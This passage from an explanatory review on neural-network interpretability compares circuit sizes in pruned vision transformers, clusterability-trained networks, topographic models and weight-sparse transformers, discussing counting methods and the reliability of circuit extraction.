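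### Fewer weights, but no fewer nodes

Zhang found circuits for 100 classes in each model. The table compares the original with the two Wanda versions fine-tuned on labels. The shared core is the set of nodes that appear in at least 90% of a model's class circuits.

| Model | Modularity gap | Average circuit size (share of all nodes) | Circuit's share of the model's remaining weights | Shared core relative to circuit size |
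|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% | 0.177 |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% | 0.184 |
| 90% of weights removed | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% | 0.197 |

The pruned models' circuits contain about 3 times fewer weights than the original's at 70% pruning and about 9 times fewer at 90%. A diagram of them would have far fewer lines, but this doesn't show that the decisions became simpler, because sparser networks give sparser circuits, as in Nainani's experiments. If pruning had left a circuit's nodes unchanged and removed 70% of their weights, the circuit would have 3.3 times fewer weights. Removing 90% would leave it with 10 times fewer. The actual reductions are slightly smaller because the pruned circuits take up a slightly larger share of the remaining weights.

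Counting nodes avoids this problem because pruning removes individual weights and keeps every node, so a circuit's node count can fall only if the decision depends on fewer nodes. The node count also better reflects how much work a circuit takes to understand, since each node needs an explanation. Across the four Wanda-pruned models, two fine-tuned on labels and two distilled, the circuits were between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points larger than the original model's. They were also shared between classes at least as much.

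The increase is small, and fine-tuning explains part of it. When Zhang compared the original only with the fine-tuned copy and the label-trained 70% version, the unpruned copy's circuits were 0.24 points larger than the original's, and the pruned model's were another 0.58 points larger than the copy's. The 15% matters more to a reader, because it amounts to about 11,000 nodes for a single yes-or-no decision. There is also no single list of nodes to explain. When Zhang repeated a search with the images in the same order, only about 65% of the nodes that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

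Pruning could still help a reader, because a neuron with 30 inputs is easier to trace than one with 100. Zhang did not test whether individual nodes of pruned circuits were easier to explain. The study did measure how well the 50 most influential neurons in the last block separated each class from the others, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The average was 0.853 in the original model and 0.791 after pruning to 70%. A copy that was fine-tuned but not pruned scored 0.773, so fine-tuning had caused the drop, and the pruned model's neurons were slightly more selective than the copy's. In a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, pruning made neurons less selective.

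### Putting the pruned weights back

A circuit that reproduces a model's decisions might still be an artefact of the search. To check this, Zhang removed 70% of the original model's weights without fine-tuning, so that all the damage came from the missing weights. For each class, Zhang restored some of the removed weights inside the circuit found in the original model and measured how much of the lost confidence in that class returned.

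Accuracy on American alligators had fallen from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights in that class's own circuit brought it back to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring weights in each class's own circuit undid 93% of the total damage, though the restored weights were on average only 3.6% of those in the model's 12 blocks. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%. In the strictest comparison, restoring weights from outside the circuit that matched the circuit's restored weights in number, layer and pruning score undid 8% of the damage, compared with 94% for weights in the class's own circuit.

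This is strong evidence that the circuits contain what each class depends on, and it suggests that damaging a circuit's weights will harm its class more than others. The test used only circuits from the original model, so there is less direct evidence for the pruned models' circuits. It also doesn't show what any node represents or how the nodes recognize an alligator.

### How far the result depends on the method

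Zhang's appendices repeat the size comparison in many ways. The table shows how many percentage points larger the distilled models' circuits are than the original's, with circuit size measured as a percentage of all nodes. An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero, so the data don't establish a difference.

| Comparison | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, 100 classes | +0.57 | +0.84 |
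| Replacing nodes with activations from other images, 20 classes | +1.09 | +0.18* |
| No LayerNorm clamp, 20 classes | −0.18* | −2.32* |
| Matching agreement without correcting for chance, 100 classes | +0.29* | −0.53* |
| Accepting less accurate circuits (κ of 0.4), 98 classes | +0.26 | −0.03* |
| DeiT-B, 20 classes | +1.25 | +1.09* |

No setting reliably made the circuits smaller, so the conclusion that pruning didn't simplify them is fairly secure. The claim that pruning made them larger is well supported at 70% but weaker at 90%. Heavily pruned models lost almost all their accuracy when a random 10% of nodes were replaced with their averages, whereas the original model kept 76% of its accuracy. Heavily pruned models may therefore need extra nodes just to withstand mean ablation, and the increase at 90% mostly disappeared when Zhang used activations from other images instead of averages.

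The results also come from only two models of similar design. Other pruning methods, such as removing whole neurons, could give different results because they do reduce the number of nodes.

### Training a network to keep its clusters apart

Pruning does not reorganize a network around separate groups, but clusterability training tries to. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided the neurons on each side of a layer into equal groups before training, usually four, and paired the groups. They measured clusterability as

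C = sum of squared weights inside the paired groups / sum of all squared weights

and trained the network to minimize

total loss = task loss − λ × C

This resembles a locality penalty with only two distances, one for connections within groups and one for connections between them. The groups are arbitrary, so training has to fit the computation to them. The paper gives λ as 40 in one place and 20 in another, but says the results were stable across different values.

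Ordinary networks have a clusterability close to chance, which is 1 divided by the number of groups. In the small language model Pythia-70m, clusterability with four groups rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two rounds of fine-tuning with the new loss.

Groups can still communicate when C is near 1, because C squares the weights, which makes small ones count for very little. If a layer connects 64 neurons to 64 others and has four groups, it has 1,024 weights inside groups and 3,072 between them. If every weight inside a group is 0.1 and every weight between groups is 0.01, C is 0.97, but the connections between groups still have 23% of the total absolute weight. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, far fewer connections were enough to keep modules from specializing.

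Golechha and colleagues tested specialization in a small convolutional network, an image model that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. They trained it to sort photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. They then tested each group of neurons twice, once with all the other groups switched off and once with only that group switched off. A group is sufficient for a class if it can recognize that class alone, and necessary if the network can't recognize the class without it. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, they reported that groups specialized in certain classes. For example, one group was both necessary and sufficient for deer.

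That observation needs a baseline, because any quarter of an ordinary layer's neurons will probably matter more for some classes than for others. In a revised version from July 2025, Golechha and colleagues reported that the groups were no more specialized than groups in networks trained without the clusterability term. They changed the title to *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* and concluded that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". A version of the language model Gemma with separate groups also did not specialize by topic on chemistry questions, and it performed worse.

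One possible reason is that every group in the image model could still use the whole image. The penalty seems to have applied only to a layer near the end, after earlier layers had combined information from all parts of the image. Béna and Goodman also found weaker specialization when both modules received both digits.

### Smaller circuits without specialized groups

Clustering did make the circuits for individual classes smaller. Golechha and colleagues removed weights step by step as long as the network could still recognize a given class. The circuits left in networks trained without the clusterability term had on average 61% more parameters than those left in the clustered networks.

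This result is based on counting weights, which was misleading in the case of pruning, but the same explanation doesn't work here. Golechha and colleagues point out that removing every connection between groups would eliminate only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, or less than 0.4%. That figure of 1,024 appears to be the number of weights inside the groups, as in the example above. With 3,072 weights between groups, the share is 1.1%, which is still much too small to explain a 38% reduction.

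The smaller circuits may therefore reflect a real, though perhaps simple, change in the computation. About 97% of the network's parameters connect the image filters to one layer of 64 neurons, with 4,096 weights per neuron. If a class depended on fewer of those neurons, its circuit would be considerably smaller, even if the remaining neurons came from all four groups. Counting the nodes would test this explanation.

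In a more direct test of whether changing the wiring changes the procedure, Golechha and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition and made all its parts completely clusterable, with no loss of accuracy. The input numbers still formed circles at a few frequencies, much like those Nanda and colleagues found in an ordinary network. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the two networks use the same algorithm. The circles alone don't prove this, since both the Clock and Pizza algorithms use them, but separating the weights cleanly evidently didn't require a new way of representing numbers.

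### Spatial layouts in larger models

Some larger models do have neurons with positions, because researchers wanted them to resemble the brain, where neighbouring cells often respond to similar things. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, trained several image and language models with a loss term that encourages this layout. They report that the models process features more locally and that their activity spans fewer dimensions. *TopoLM* (2024) used a similar term in a language model and found clusters of units that preferred nouns or verbs. *Topoformer* (2025) restricted communication inside the attention layers to nearby units and left further interpretability work for later.

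TopoNets and TopoLM encourage neighbouring units to be alike instead of penalizing each connection in proportion to its length. If a cluster prefers verbs, we know which words activate it, but not what the model does with that activity. In the most direct test of single units so far, Ranka and colleagues found that a spatial layout did not make neurons more selective.

### Language models with mostly zero weights

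The best evidence that sparse wiring can simplify a computation comes from language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero, up to 999 in every 1,000. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

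Some of these circuits also pass the tests of legibility from the first section. One circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate that one list is inside another. From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full network, not just the extracted circuit, made those mistakes.

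Several differences could explain why sparsity helped here but not in Zhang's models. Zhang's hypothesis is that a network can organize its computation around sparse weights if it learns under that constraint, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organized. Gao and colleagues' networks also started with all their weights, but they kept learning as weights were gradually removed, while Zhang's had only two passes through the training data to adapt. Length penalties also act during learning, so on this hypothesis they could simplify a computation where pruning does not.

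The tasks also differ. Choosing between a single and a double quotation mark has a short solution that a person can state in advance. Nobody knows a short rule for telling an alligator from 999 other kinds of object in a photograph, so there may be no small circuit to find. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for close study because the circuits looked simple. They also say that concepts in more complex tasks often remain spread over several nodes that also do other things.

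Finally, Gao and colleagues count connections, which favours sparse models for the same reason it misled in Zhang's case. That probably doesn't fully explain why their sparse models had smaller circuits. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three tasks but counted nodes instead. Sparse models still had clearly smaller circuits on two tasks, with a weaker and less consistent advantage on the third.

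Drori also found that the extraction method can produce misleading circuits. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names in a sentence. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the extracted circuits did this, and failed whenever both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it must have been doing something else. Preventing LayerNorm from amplifying the remaining nodes made the circuits much larger, which is why Zhang introduced the clamp.

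These problems leave the factor of 16 uncertain. But they concern the search for circuits, not sparse training itself, and the successful prediction about long lists does not depend on circuit size. Researchers could apply Zhang's method to Gao and colleagues' models, with a LayerNorm clamp, matched fidelity and a count of nodes. They could also train a vision transformer with sparse weights, as Zhang suggests, and add a version with a length penalty. Computing power is an obstacle, since Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as equally capable dense ones.
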